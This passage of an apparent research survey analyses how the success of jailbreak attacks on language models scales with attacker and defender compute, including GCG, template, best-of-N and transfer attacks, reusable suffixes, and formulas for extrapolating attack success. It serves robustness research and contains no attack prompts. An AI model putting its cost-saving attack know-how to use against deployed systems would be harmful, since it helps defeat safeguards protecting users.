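| + training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| + training on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| + reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3, 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
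| Qwen3, 4B, with safety reinforcement learning | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

These totals don't fit the published compute formula. The judge has 8 billion parameters, and the paper gives its average input as about 2,000 tokens. One judge run would then take 2 × 8 billion × 2,000, or 32 TFLOPs, and every attack needs at least one. Yet eleven entries in the table are below 32. The likely reason, found in the paper's appendix, is that the request and the reply are cut to 2,500 characters in total before the judge reads them, which is roughly 600 tokens plus instructions. An input of about 500 tokens, which takes 8 TFLOPs, fits the smallest totals well. With that correction, one step against the 7B model takes about 11.5 TFLOPs for the template attack (3.5 for the reply and 8 for the judge) and about 195 for the gradient attack.

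The correction matters for the paper's finding about model size. From the 0.5B to the 7B model, compute rises 20-fold for the gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects strongly against attacks that use a lot of compute and only a little against those that use less. But the judge uses the same amount of compute whatever the size of the target. A reply from the 0.5B model takes only about 0.25 TFLOPs, so the judge accounts for nearly all of the 8.2 TFLOPs. Without the judge, even an unchanged number of template attempts would take about 14 times as much compute on the 7B model, because that model is 14 times larger. Most of the contrast between 20 and 2.8 therefore comes from counting the judge's compute as part of the attack.

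The success rates after ten steps don't depend on this choice, and they show a smaller difference. From the smallest model to the largest, the gradient attack's rate fell from 99% to 73%, and the template attack's fell from 99% to 94%. Ten steps is also a short run for GCG, which Howe and colleagues ran for up to 128 iterations.

The results for training stages are more reliable, because all four Tulu 3 models are the same size and were scored by the same judge. Training on example answers made the model much harder to attack, but the later stages undid part of this. In those stages, the compute for the template attack fell from 52.4 TFLOPs to 25.7, and its success rate after ten steps rose from 50% to 90%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference data contain few attacks and that rewards for correct answers do not reinforce refusals. The pattern also appeared on a second benchmark,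 although the two benchmarks share some requests.

Safety training also helped against some attacks but not others. The version of Qwen3 with safety reinforcement learning took more compute to attack with rewriting or templates, but less with gradients. The gradient attack succeeded on 36% of requests against the ordinary model and 67% against the safety-trained one. The developers had trained the safety-trained model on attacks in natural language, and gradient search produces a different kind of string. The compute needed for the template attack also varied about fivefold between categories of harm. A single figure for the compute needed to attack a model can therefore depend on which attack and which requests the researchers chose.

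### Fractions of pretraining, time and money

Dividing by pretraining compute makes models of different sizes comparable only if they were all trained on the same amount of text, as the Pythia models were. The developers of Qwen2.5 did not publish the number of training tokens for each size. Howe and colleagues estimated 18 trillion for the 0.5B model and 10.5 trillion for the larger ones, using the published total and the pattern in the previous generation. On these estimates, the same attack is a 35 to 60 times smaller fraction of pretraining compute for a Qwen2.5 model than for a Pythia model of equal size. The attack itself uses the same compute in both cases, so these fractions are useful for comparing models within a family but misleading for comparisons between families.

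Measuring effort as a fraction of pretraining compute suits defenders better than attackers. A developer may well set the safety budget as a share of the pretraining budget, but an attacker's budget has no reason to grow with the target. A millionth of pretraining compute is 10^15 FLOP for a model that took 10^21 to pretrain, and 10^20 FLOP for one that took 10^26. If a successful attack takes that same fraction for both models, the larger one takes 100,000 times as much compute to attack, which is a great improvement for the defender if attackers' resources stay the same.

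Processor time is closer to what people pay for, but it depends on hardware and software as well as on the attack. He, Lin and colleagues found that a method with about 31% fewer FLOP cut processor time by 32% on a Pythia model. On a Qwen2.5 model, 41% fewer FLOP cut it by only 13%, because some work, such as moving data in memory, did not shrink. Processor time can vary even more between tasks. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, adversarial training of a 3-billion-parameter model that scores chatbot replies took about 36 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while training a model a fifth of that size to rank search results took about 160.

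Rented processors, paid access and staff can all be measured in money. *The Trojan Example* (2025) estimates that five rounds of a rewriting attack on GPT-4o cost 1.85 cents at list prices. About 97% of this pays for the target's replies, and the attacker's own model costs almost nothing. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a single factor converts FLOP into money, so attacks rank the same in either unit. This works if the attacker rents the hardware for everything, but not if part of the bill is for paid access, because the price per operation then differs between the target and the attacker's own model. Prices also change over time, so a curve in dollars reflects changes in the market as well as changes in robustness.

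None of these units includes the work of inventing an attack. The template attack seems to take little effort partly because its FLOP count leaves out the work people did to write its eight templates. Human effort matters most against new defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who broke 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time with attacks adapted to each one, although the original tests had reported almost no successes. Some testers of deployed systems now record expert hours, which would capture this effort. But the number of hours depends on who does the work, and there is no fixed rate for converting hours to FLOPs. Publishing an attack also reduces the hours that the next attacker needs, perhaps to zero.

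### Costs paid once and costs paid per attack

A mismatch in what researchers count matters more than the choice of unit. A developer does adversarial training once per model, and the result protects against every later attack, while an attacker must use compute again for each input. Howe and colleagues therefore divided the compute for attacking a whole dataset by the number of examples, to estimate how much compute one attacker needs for a chance of one success. This per-example figure is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't show which side uses more compute overall.

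Let D be the one-off cost of the defence, c the attackers' cost per input and n the number of inputs they attack. Attackers may also have a one-off cost S, for example for developing a tool. Their total is S + n·c, which equals the defender's cost when

n = (D − S) / c

The Spam example from the previous section has D = 10^−5 and c = 10^−6, both as fractions of pretraining compute. If S is zero, the attacker and defender have used equal amounts of compute after 10 emails.

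| Emails attacked | Attackers' total | Defender's total | Who spends more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−6 | 10^−5 | defender, 10 times |
| 10 | 10^−5 | 10^−5 | equal |
| 1,000 | 10^−3 | 10^−5 | attackers, 100 times |
| 1,000, with one reusable string | about 10^−6 | 10^−5 | defender, nearly 10 times |

The measurements are the same in every row, but the first row alone suggests that defending takes ten times as much compute as attacking, while the third suggests that it takes a hundredth as much. The defence looks better still when compute is counted per successful attack. The training cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to under 10%, so attackers used about two millionths of pretraining compute per success before it and more than ten millionths afterwards. By the second success, the training has added more to the attackers' total compute than the defender used to carry it out.

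With heavier training, an attacker must attack more emails to match the defender's total number of iterations. Over five rounds of training the largest Pythia model, the defender ran about 41,600 GCG iterations, attacking 200 emails per round with 19 to 64 iterations each. The evaluation attacks used up to 128 iterations per email, so an attacker using all 128 would match the defender after about 325 emails. Model size doesn't affect this comparison because both sides run the same search on the same model.

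Which row to use depends on the decision. To judge whether the defence is worth the effort, a developer should use the total over all expected attacks. But each attacker compares only their own effort with their own gain. Even if a thousand attackers together use a hundred times as much compute as the defender, that will not deter any of them if each can get the millionth of pretraining compute they need. On the graph, counting n attacks instead of one moves an equal-success line upwards without changing its slope, provided that n stays the same as the defence grows.

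The last row of the table assumes that one string works on every email, so attackers need to search only once. Real strings are less general, but many work more than once. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) covers 1,200 GCG strings, each optimized for a single harmful request to a model with 2 billion parameters. Most of them also worked on at least 2% of the other requests. Even a string with a 2% success rate can be worth reusing, because each try takes only a reply and a check. At the corrected compute figures for the 7B model above, the 50 tries needed for one success would take 575 TFLOPs. A new search takes up to about 800 TFLOPs per success, since it averages 400 per request and may work on only half of them. Howe and colleagues searched separately for each input, so their curves leave out this saving.

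Attackers can also search on a small model and use the result on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on a small model and sent the resulting strings to Qwen3-8B. They identify the small model as Qwen2.5-0.5B in their results, but name a different model with 8 billion parameters in their methods section. Each search step on Qwen2.5-0.5B takes about a sixteenth of the compute it would take on the target. The strings succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and on 6% of those in the second benchmark. Searching beyond the first few steps added almost nothing. Transfer therefore reduces the compute needed for some successes, but in this test it could not achieve a high success rate within the budget.

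Some attackers also require a large one-off effort. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey of attacks on game-playing and control systems, records set-up effort and running effort separately because a trained attacker takes a lot of effort to create but then needs only one forward pass per attack. The same trade-off appears in attacks on language models. In *TROJail* (2025), about 100 GPU-hours of training produced an attacker that needed 6.5 model queries per attack, compared with 27 to 29 for methods without training. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate the break-even point. Training used the equivalent of 6.3 billion tokens and saved about 710,000 tokens per attack, so it broke even after roughly 8,900 attacks. Over the 11,760 attacks in the study, total token use, including training,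 was about 8% lower than for the method without training.

Many papers count only the effort of running an attack, not of preparing it. In *One Leak Away* (2025), for example, an attack takes about 3 minutes per prompt against 10 for GCG, but this excludes a preparation step that GCG doesn't need. Defenders also do work that goes unreported. They must retrain for each new model and often for each new kind of attack, and then test the result. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, the most demanding test of a 3-billion-parameter model took about 24 GPU-hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training. The defence compute that Howe and colleagues plotted includes training and search but not this kind of testing.

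## Choosing a formula to fit

A study that measures effort in FLOP produces a set of points, each pairing a budget with an attack success rate. To extrapolate from them, the researcher must choose a formula, which involves an assumption about untested budgets. Some formulas fix in advance the success rate that the curve approaches at large budgets. Others leave it to be estimated from the data, which works only if the tested budgets are large enough to show where the curve levels off.

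### The log-logit line

Howe and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logit of attack success against the logarithm of attack compute. If p is the success rate and κ the attack compute, the line is

log₁₀(p/(1−p)) = a·log₁₀ κ + b

Raising ten to the power of each side gives the odds of success as a power law, p/(1−p) = 10^b·κ^a. Solving for p then gives

p = 10^b·κ^a / (1 + 10^b·κ^a)

Pharmacologists call the same curve the Hill equation and use it to relate a drug's dose to its effect. The slope a determines how steeply the success rate rises, and the rate reaches 50% at κ = 10^(−b/a). Changing the unit of compute, such as from FLOP to a fraction of the model's pretraining compute, changes b but not a. The disputes about units in the previous section therefore don't affect the slope for any single model.

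When success is rare, 10^b·κ^a is small and the denominator is close to 1, so p ≈ 10^b·κ^a, a power law with exponent a. When success is nearly certain, the failure rate 1 − p = 1/(1 + 10^b·κ^a) is approximately 10^(−b)·κ^(−a), a power law with exponent −a. With a = 1, doubling the compute raises a 1% success rate to about 2% and lowers a 1% failure rate to about 0.5%. The formula thus assumes that extra compute reduces a small failure rate by the same factor as it raises a small success rate, which need not be true of attacks on language models.

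The formula also forces p towards 0 for a very small budget and towards 1 for a very large one. The lower limit is reasonable for classifiers, because the success rate counts only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack. The upper limit is a guess. If 40% of requests resist an attack however long it runs, the true logit stops rising at about 0.18, while the fitted line keeps rising. If the data include both the rise and the flat part, the best-fitting line has a lower slope a, as it would if the attack were making slow progress. A low fitted slope for a large model could therefore mean that each FLOP achieves less against it, or that the attack can't break some inputs at all.

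The same thing happens on the defender's side, where the slope against defence compute is negative and the line predicts that attack success will approach zero. If attack success had a real floor of 2%, the logit would never fall below −1.69, but the line would. A log-logit line can fit the measurements well on either side, but it cannot reveal a floor or a ceiling because the formula has no constant for one.

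### Adding a constant for the limit

The simplest remedy is a power law plus a constant. For attack success against defence compute D it reads

p = f + A·D^(−α)

where f is the floor. For attack success against attack compute it becomes p = c − A·κ^(−α), where c is the ceiling. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, trace this formula in neural-network research back to work by Cortes and colleagues in 1994, who used it to relate test error to the amount of training data.

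For a success rate, the formula works only on the part of the curve near the limit, because at small budgets the defence version exceeds 100% and the attack version drops below zero. The attack version also requires each doubling of compute to add less than the previous one did, so it can't describe an attack whose success rate climbs slowly at first and faster later.

A log-logit line with free limits avoids both problems:

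(p − f)/(c − p) = B·κ^a

Setting f = 0 and c = 1 gives the line that Howe and colleagues used, with B = 10^b. The formula is a special case of one that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed in 2022 for ordinary accuracy. Caballero and colleagues included that more general formula in their comparisons. In it, the term c − p has its own exponent, so the curve can leave the lower limit and approach the upper limit at different rates. Each extra constant has to be estimated from the same few points.

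### The saturating exponential

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, chose a different formula for chat models, a saturating exponential. They treated each attack as an optimization with a limited budget and fitted the formula to its success score against cumulative FLOP, a common scale for all the attacks. They used the fitted curves to compare the efficiency of four kinds of jailbreak: optimization-based attacks, rewriting that refines a prompt in response to earlier attempts, sampling many candidates and selecting among them, and genetic search, which varies and recombines prompts and keeps the most successful. They ran these attacks against several model families and sizes with a diverse set of harmful goals.

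In its usual form, a saturating exponential that starts from zero is

p = c·(1 − e^(−κ/κ₀))

Here c is the ceiling and κ₀ is the compute at which the curve has covered 63% of the distance to it. Each unit of compute closes the same share of the remaining gap. The formula would be exact if an attack could break a fraction c of the requests, those requests were equally hard, and every FLOP had the same chance of success.

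The formula's two constants are easy to compare between attacks: one is the ceiling an attack can reach, and the other is how fast it approaches that ceiling. But the formula is rigid. At small budgets it is always a power law with exponent 1, and near the ceiling it levels off quickly. It goes from 5% to 95% of the ceiling as compute rises 58-fold, while a log-logit line needs a 361-fold increase with a slope of 1 and a 130,000-fold increase with a slope of 0.5.

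Wang and colleagues found that prompting-based attacks tended to be the most efficient per FLOP, ahead of optimization-based ones. To explain the gap, they compared the two kinds of update from the same starting state, and the prompt-based updates made better progress. The ranking agrees with measurements by Ehghaghi and colleagues, who did not fit a formula. It is also safer to rely on than a forecast, because it depends mostly on the measured part of the curve.

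The ceiling is much less secure. They also found that vulnerability depended strongly on the goal, with misinformation typically easier to elicit than other harms. If goals differ in difficulty, the average over them no longer follows a single exponential. Suppose half of the requests have κ₀ = 1, the other half have κ₀ = 100, and the attack can eventually break all of them. The overall rate is 49% at a budget of 3 and 55% at a budget of 10, so the curve seems to level off a little above 50%. But the rate reaches 82% at a budget of 100 and practically 100% at 1,000. A saturating exponential fitted only to budgets up to 10 would put the ceiling far too low. Repeated attempts are even harder to describe with one simple formula. In *Escaping Alignment*, the local exponent rises from 0.1 to above 2 with no sign of settling.

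Diminishing returns alone are weak evidence for a ceiling below 100%, because a log-logit line can slow down just as early and still approach 100% in the end. Recent tests of frontier models show the early slowdown that a saturating curve would produce. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) records the refinement step at which each jailbreak first succeeded. TAP, an attack that tries several rewrites at each step, had 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 on the first step, and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. By the third step, there were few new successes. A log-logit line with a slope of 0.3 and a success rate of 10% after one step gives a similar pattern. It reaches 18% after ten steps, so more than half of the successes in those ten steps come on the first.

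### Broken power laws

All the formulas so far assume that whatever governs the curve inside the data continues to govern it outside. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that lets the slope change. On logarithmic axes, a broken power law is a chain of nearly straight segments with smooth bends, called breaks, between them. With one break it reads

y = L + A·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/s))^(−c₁·s)

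L is the limit and A is the overall level. The slope is −c₀ before the break at x = d and −(c₀ + c₁) after it. The constant s sets how gradual the bend is, and small values give a sharp corner. Without a break, the formula reduces to a power law plus a constant. Each break adds three constants, so the formula has six with one break and nine with two.

The log-logit line is a broken power law with one break. Its first segment has slope a, its second is flat at 100%, and the break lies at the compute that gives 50% success. The line's two constants, a and b, determine all six constants of the general broken power law. Fitting the general formula instead uses the data to test what the log-logit line assumes.

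Caballero and colleagues tested five formulas by fitting them to results at smaller scales and predicting results at larger ones. They measured error rates or loss as training data increased, not attack success. The broken power law extrapolated most accurately on 50 of 72 image tasks and 15 of 20 language tasks, while the next-best formula came first on 10 image tasks and 2 language tasks. The broken power law's flexibility sometimes made its predictions worse, and on one image task its logarithmic error was more than twice that of a plain power law. The paper also reports accurate extrapolation of adversarial robustness in image models.

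Caballero and colleagues' experiment with four-digit addition shows a limit that applies to any formula. Data from before a sharp break, however precise, are almost no help in predicting what follows it. A small model's performance improved much faster once the training set passed about 415 examples, and they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. Even when they simulated the fitted curve without noise, as if they had averaged over infinitely many training runs, they still needed points up to 415.

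Nobody knows where such breaks might lie in robustness curves. In 2024, Howe and colleagues thought they saw one at about 100 million parameters, in how well training against random strings protected models from GCG, and asked whether others might appear at larger sizes. The later paper did not reproduce that pattern, but the question applies to every extrapolated curve.

### Model size

No formula yet satisfactorily describes attack success as a function of model size. In a 2024 FAR.AI report, Howe and colleagues found no "clean functional relationship" even among adversarially trained models, whose robustness generally rose with size. They suggested that a relationship might be hidden because success rates saturate near 0 and 1 and because the models spanned only two orders of magnitude in size.

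The 2025 paper at least partly addressed both problems, since its classifiers span more than three orders of magnitude in size and its graphs show attack success on a logit scale. But it gives no formula for the success rate as a function of size. Howe and colleagues instead fitted how the attack slopes change with size, and the results for RandomToken are as mixed as those for GCG and BEAST. On Pythia, larger models generally had flatter slopes on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, and usually on PasswordMatch. They had steeper slopes on WordLength, as they did with BEAST on Spam, so extra attack compute raised the odds of success faster against large models than against small ones. A general formula would need a size term whose sign depends on the task and the attack.

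The straight line relating slope to size also gives absurd results when extended far enough. For GCG on IMDB, the slope falls by 0.42 for each tenfold increase in parameters. If the largest Pythia model, with 11.6 billion parameters, had a slope of 0.5, the line would reach zero at about 180 billion parameters. Beyond that size, it would imply that attacking harder makes success less likely. A formula that multiplied the slope by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in parameters would keep the slope positive, and it might fit the measured sizes about as well.

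On Spam, attack success rose between 123.7 million and 6.7 billion parameters, although the smallest models were the easiest to attack in the 2024 tests. A broken power law can fit a curve that changes direction, which the other formulas here can't. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey, identifies this ability as the formula's contribution. But using it here would be risky, because differences between training runs can produce such a change by chance. Caballero and colleagues found that results vary more between runs when model size is on the horizontal axis than when, for example, the amount of data is. With eight sizes of GPT-3, they could predict the largest model's results from the other seven on some tasks, but on many others the results were so noisy that they would have needed considerably more sizes, and Pythia has only ten.

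Canale's reanalysis avoided the problem by fixing the success rate at 10% and fitting a power law to the compute needed to reach it. Unlike a success rate, compute has no upper bound, so a power law suits it better. Another option is to replace size with measured capability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) does this with an S-shaped function of the capability gap between attacker and target.

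### Three formulas on the same five points

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose an attack is run on the same 500 harmful requests at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of compute per request, and succeeds on 37, 67, 117, 188 and 263 of them, respectively. The table compares three formulas fitted by least squares to the five success rates. The free-ceiling formula is the log-logit line with its lower limit fixed at zero and its upper limit estimated from the data.

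| Budget | Measured | Log-logit line | Log-logit, free ceiling | Saturating exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 13.4% | 13.7% | 13.5% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.6% | 23.4% |
| 8 | 37.6% | 37.0% | 37.4% | 37.9% |
| 16 | 52.6% | 53.0% | 52.6% | 52.5% |
| 1,600 (100 times the largest) | – | 98.9% | 86.5% | 61.5% |
| 160,000 (10,000 times the largest) | – | 99.99% | 87.0% | 61.5% |

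All of the formulas fit every data point to within 0.6 percentage points. Each measured rate is based on 500 requests and has a standard error of 1.2 to 2.2 points, so the data give no reason to prefer one formula to another. But at 100 times the largest budget, the predicted share of requests that still resist the attack is about 1%, 14% or 39%, depending on the formula. At 10,000 times, it is about 0.015% for the log-logit line and about 38.5% for the saturating exponential.

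The data rule out a power law plus a constant. Under that formula, each doubling of the budget should add less than the one before, but here the gains grow from 6 points to 10, 14.2 and 15. A broken power law with one break has six constants, and five data points can't determine them.

### How to choose

The first check is to plot the residuals, the differences between the measured and fitted rates, against budget. If the formula has the right shape, the residuals scatter around zero. If it leaves out a ceiling, the measured rates lie above the curve in the middle and fall increasingly below it at the largest budgets. In the example, the log-logit line's last two residuals are +0.6 and −0.4 points, which may indicate a ceiling but is well within the noise. A high R² is only weak evidence that the formula is right, since almost any rising curve fits five rising points closely.

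Points from one attack run also form a smoother curve than independent measurements would. A request broken after 8 iterations still counts as broken after 16, so neighbouring points share most of their random error. Running the attack on a different set of requests gives a better idea of the real scatter.

The scale used to measure errors also affects the fit. With 500 requests, a rate of 1% has about five times the standard error of a rate of 50% on a logit scale. An ordinary straight-line fit weights both equally, so the noisiest points can tilt the line. Rates of exactly 0 or 100% have no finite logit, and dropping them removes the most extreme results. Caballero and colleagues minimized the squared error in log(y + 1), which behaves almost like ordinary squared error when y is small. For success rates of a few percent expressed as fractions, a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would have almost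 no effect on the fit. A fit that uses the number of successes and attempts at each budget weights every point properly, including the zeros.

A stricter check is to leave some measurements out of the fit and predict them. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) does this for jailbreaks that put examples of harmful behaviour in the prompt. It fits an S-shaped formula to some combinations of example number, harmful share, variety and attack strength, then predicts the success rate for others. For a forecast, the points left out should be those with the largest budgets, because predicting a point between two known ones is only a weak test of extrapolation. Caballero and colleagues held back the largest few of the points available for fitting, chose the number of breaks that best predicted them, and then tested the finished formula on even larger scales.

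The held-out budgets also have to be far enough from the fitted ones that the formulas' predictions differ by more than the noise. In the example, when fitted to only the first four points, the log-logit line predicts about 54% for the fifth and the saturating exponential predicts about 51%. The measured 52.6% is halfway between them. A new measurement at a budget of 32 would help more, because the fits to all the points predict 68% and 60% there. Distinguishing the log-logit line from its free-ceiling version would take a measurement at a budget of about 64, where they predict 81% and 75%.

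Estimating a ceiling or floor from the data is worthwhile once the measured rates visibly depart from the straight line over several budgets. Before that, the estimate means little. In the example, the best-fitting ceiling is 87%, but any ceiling between 70% and 100% fits every point to within 1.2 percentage points, which is less than one standard error. Formal tests for a floor are limited by a similar lack of information at the low end of the scale. When the limit can't be estimated well from the data, a researcher can fix it at several plausible values and publish the forecast for each.

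Ehghaghi and colleagues took the most cautious approach and published their measured curves without fitting a formula. Against the Tulu 3 model trained on example answers, the gradient attack succeeded on 31% of requests after ten steps and the rewriting attack on 42%. These rates may be close to a ceiling, or the attacks may have stopped too early to reach one. Without results from larger budgets, a fitted curve would only replace that uncertainty with its formula's assumption.

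## Extending curves for repeated attempts

Repeating an attempt requires no gradients or long search, so researchers can run thousands of attempts on each harmful request. They can then fit a curve to the early attempts and check its forecast against the rest, a more direct test than most other robustness curves allow.

### A power law in the number of attempts

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, made small random changes to a harmful request and sent version after version to the model until one succeeded or the attempts ran out. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests. The success rate reached 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, compared with 0.6% when they sent each request once without changes. If ASR(N) is the share of requests broken within N attempts, their curves roughly followed

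−ln ASR(N) = a·N^(−b)

With a = 3 and b = 0.3, for example, the success rate is 5% after one attempt, 47% after 100 and 83% after 10,000.

To test the formula, the team fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the rate after 10,000. The average error for text was 4.4 percentage points. Runs with image and speech requests ended at 7,200 attempts, and the average error was 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for speech. The forecasts were consistently too low for models whose final success rate was high.

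The formula implies that the success rate eventually reaches 100%. The measured curves for two models seemed to level off below that, but Hughes and colleagues attribute this to their grading. They stopped attacking a request as soon as an automatic grader reported a success. If a human reviewer later rejected that success, they counted the request as unbroken without trying it again. A plateau in such a curve can therefore come from the procedure rather than the model.

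### Why unequal requests produce a power law

If every attempt on a request succeeds with the same probability θ, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1−θ)^N. This chance falls exponentially in N, much faster than a power law. At θ = 1%, the chance that all attempts fail is 37% for 100 attempts and about 0.004% for 1,000.

A set of requests behaves differently because the easy ones break first. After N attempts, most of the unbroken requests have a θ below about 1/N. The unbroken share therefore depends on how many requests have a very small θ. It falls as a power law if the number of requests below a given θ shrinks by a constant factor each time that θ drops tenfold.

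Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that θ varies across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density

θ^(α−1)·(1−θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Averaging (1−θ)^N over this density gives the unbroken share:

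1 − ASR(N) = ∫ θ^(α−1)·(1−θ)^(β+N−1) dθ / B(α, β)

The N failures only raise the exponent of (1−θ), so the integral is another beta constant, and

ASR(N) = 1 − B(α, β+N) / B(α, β)

For large N, the unbroken share is approximately a constant times N^(−α). A small α means that many requests have a θ close to zero, so extra attempts gain little. With α = 0.37, ten times as many attempts leave 43% as many requests unbroken, and with α = 0.16 they leave 69%. (The paper describes a small α as a sign of fast-growing risk, but its equations imply the opposite.)

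In attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attacker called ADV-LLM (α = 0.16) succeeded more often on the first attempt than random text changes (α = 0.37). By the 15th attempt the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A ranking based on single attempts would therefore have been wrong for any persistent attacker.

To check the method, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests with twelve combinations of attack, target model and judge. They then drew 100 attempts per request, estimated α from the number of successes on each request, and predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points.

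A simpler method, which takes each request's measured success rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. But a request with a true success rate of θ = 0.3% per attempt has a 74% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and a 95% chance of breaking within 1,000.

The 1.66 figure somewhat overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because the true rate was above 98% in five of the twelve combinations, which left little room for error. The average error in the other seven was 2.3 points. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, the worst by 6 points. The beta distribution passed statistical tests in nine combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. The forecasts still worked fairly well where it failed, probably because a somewhat wrong shape causes little error over a tenfold extrapolation.

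The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs for a given success rate. Using 200 attempts per request, the team estimated how many would be needed for a 95% success rate in three combinations, with errors of 4% to 19%. The true numbers were between 223 and 484, so these extrapolations were also short.

### Does the power law turn exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found a power law only when the attack was weak relative to the model's safety training. They sampled many replies from Llama and OLMo models, with and without adversarial text added to the request. Without added text, the unbroken share fell roughly as C·N^(−ν). With text from GCG or another automated attack, it could fall faster:

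1 − ASR(N) ≈ C·N^(−ν)·e^(−μN)

The exponential factor soon dominates. If μ is 0.01, another 1,000 attempts cut the unbroken share by a factor of more than 20,000, whatever ν is. The effect was clear for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, while a stronger commercial model stayed close to a power law under attack.

Halder and colleagues derive both formulas from the hardest requests. If some requests have a success probability arbitrarily close to zero, a few will survive any number of attempts, and the number of survivors declines as a power law. If the attack raises every request's success probability per attempt to at least some minimum above zero, the number declines exponentially, with μ set by that minimum.

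*Escaping Alignment* explains both regimes differently. It assumes that θ is approximately log-normal across requests, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than under a beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts. The rise from 0.1 to above 2 mentioned earlier came from a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, between two attempts and several hundred. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the exponent rose more slowly, from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. With an exponent of 0.33, ten times as many attempts would leave 47% of the surviving requests unbroken, compared with 13% at 0.89.

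The paper fits three forecasts to the first 100 attempts and compares them with separate runs of 10,000 attempts, using 400 requests from AdvBench. The table converts the paper's error measure into the typical factor by which each forecast missed the unbroken share, so a perfect forecast would score 1.

| Qwen2.5 model and judge | Log-normal | Beta | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
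| 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 3B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 7B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 7B, HarmBench | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 7B, both judges agree | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The log-normal forecast was the best in every row, but the extrapolation was less demanding than "100 to 10,000" suggests. The forecast extends to more altered versions of a request, but the data for the fit included 300 replies to each of 100 versions, or 30,000 replies per request, while the test run had 10,000. Most of the attacks added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which a user of a commercial chatbot can't do, although changes to the text itself produced the same general pattern on one model.

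The paper attributes the exponential regime to the limited number of requests. Once every other request has succeeded, the curve depends only on the hardest one, whose chance of not having succeeded falls exponentially with repeated attempts. In the 3B run with the Granite judge, even the hardest request succeeded about once in 111 attempts, so the exponential decline began early. As this explanation predicts, it began sooner for smaller random subsets of the requests and later for larger ones.

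The two explanations are compatible, since a stronger attack raises the success probability of the hardest request, which brings the exponential decline within range of the experiment. But the explanations differ on what would happen with many more requests. If the attack sets a minimum probability, the decline should begin at about the same number of attempts however many requests there are. If the decline comes from the finite set of requests, its start should keep moving to larger numbers of attempts as requests are added. The subsets in *Escaping Alignment* favor the finite-set explanation for its own data, but nobody appears to have run this test on the injected attacks where Halder and colleagues found the effect.

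Judge errors can also produce an exponential decline. On the 20 hardest requests in the 3B run, a human reviewer found real harm in only 2 of 97 replies that Granite alone had flagged. About 1.4% of replies to these requests were false alarms, and at that rate a judge would wrongly count three-quarters of unbroken requests as broken within 100 attempts. Judge errors therefore account for part of the apparent minimum in that run.

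### Requests that never break

Under either a beta or a log-normal distribution, every request has some chance of breaking, so the success rate approaches 100%. A filter that always blocks a particular request would make its θ exactly zero. Feng and colleagues allow for this by adding a share π of unbreakable requests:

ASR(N) = (1 − π)·[1 − B(α, β+N) / B(α, β)]

The success rate then has a ceiling of 1 − π.

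Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, encountered this problem with defended models. They made 100 attempts on each of 100 HarmBench requests. One of the defences, SAGE, tells the model to assess a request before answering it. With SAGE, every attempt failed on 33 requests for a Llama model, 78 for a Qwen model and 85 for a Gemma model, even under the stronger of the two main attacks.

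Another of their comparisons shows how unevenly successes can be spread across requests. On the Gemma model, a separate classifier that screened requests let 4.4% of attempts succeed, while SAGE let only 0.2% succeed. If all requests had been equally difficult, 100 attempts at each of the 100 requests would have broken about 99 requests behind the classifier and 21 behind SAGE. The actual numbers were 10 and 12. Behind the classifier, all of the roughly 440 successes came from 10 requests, an average of 44 each. Feng and colleagues suspect a similar split in some of the combinations that failed their tests of the beta distribution, where unusually many requests had success rates close to 0 or 100%.

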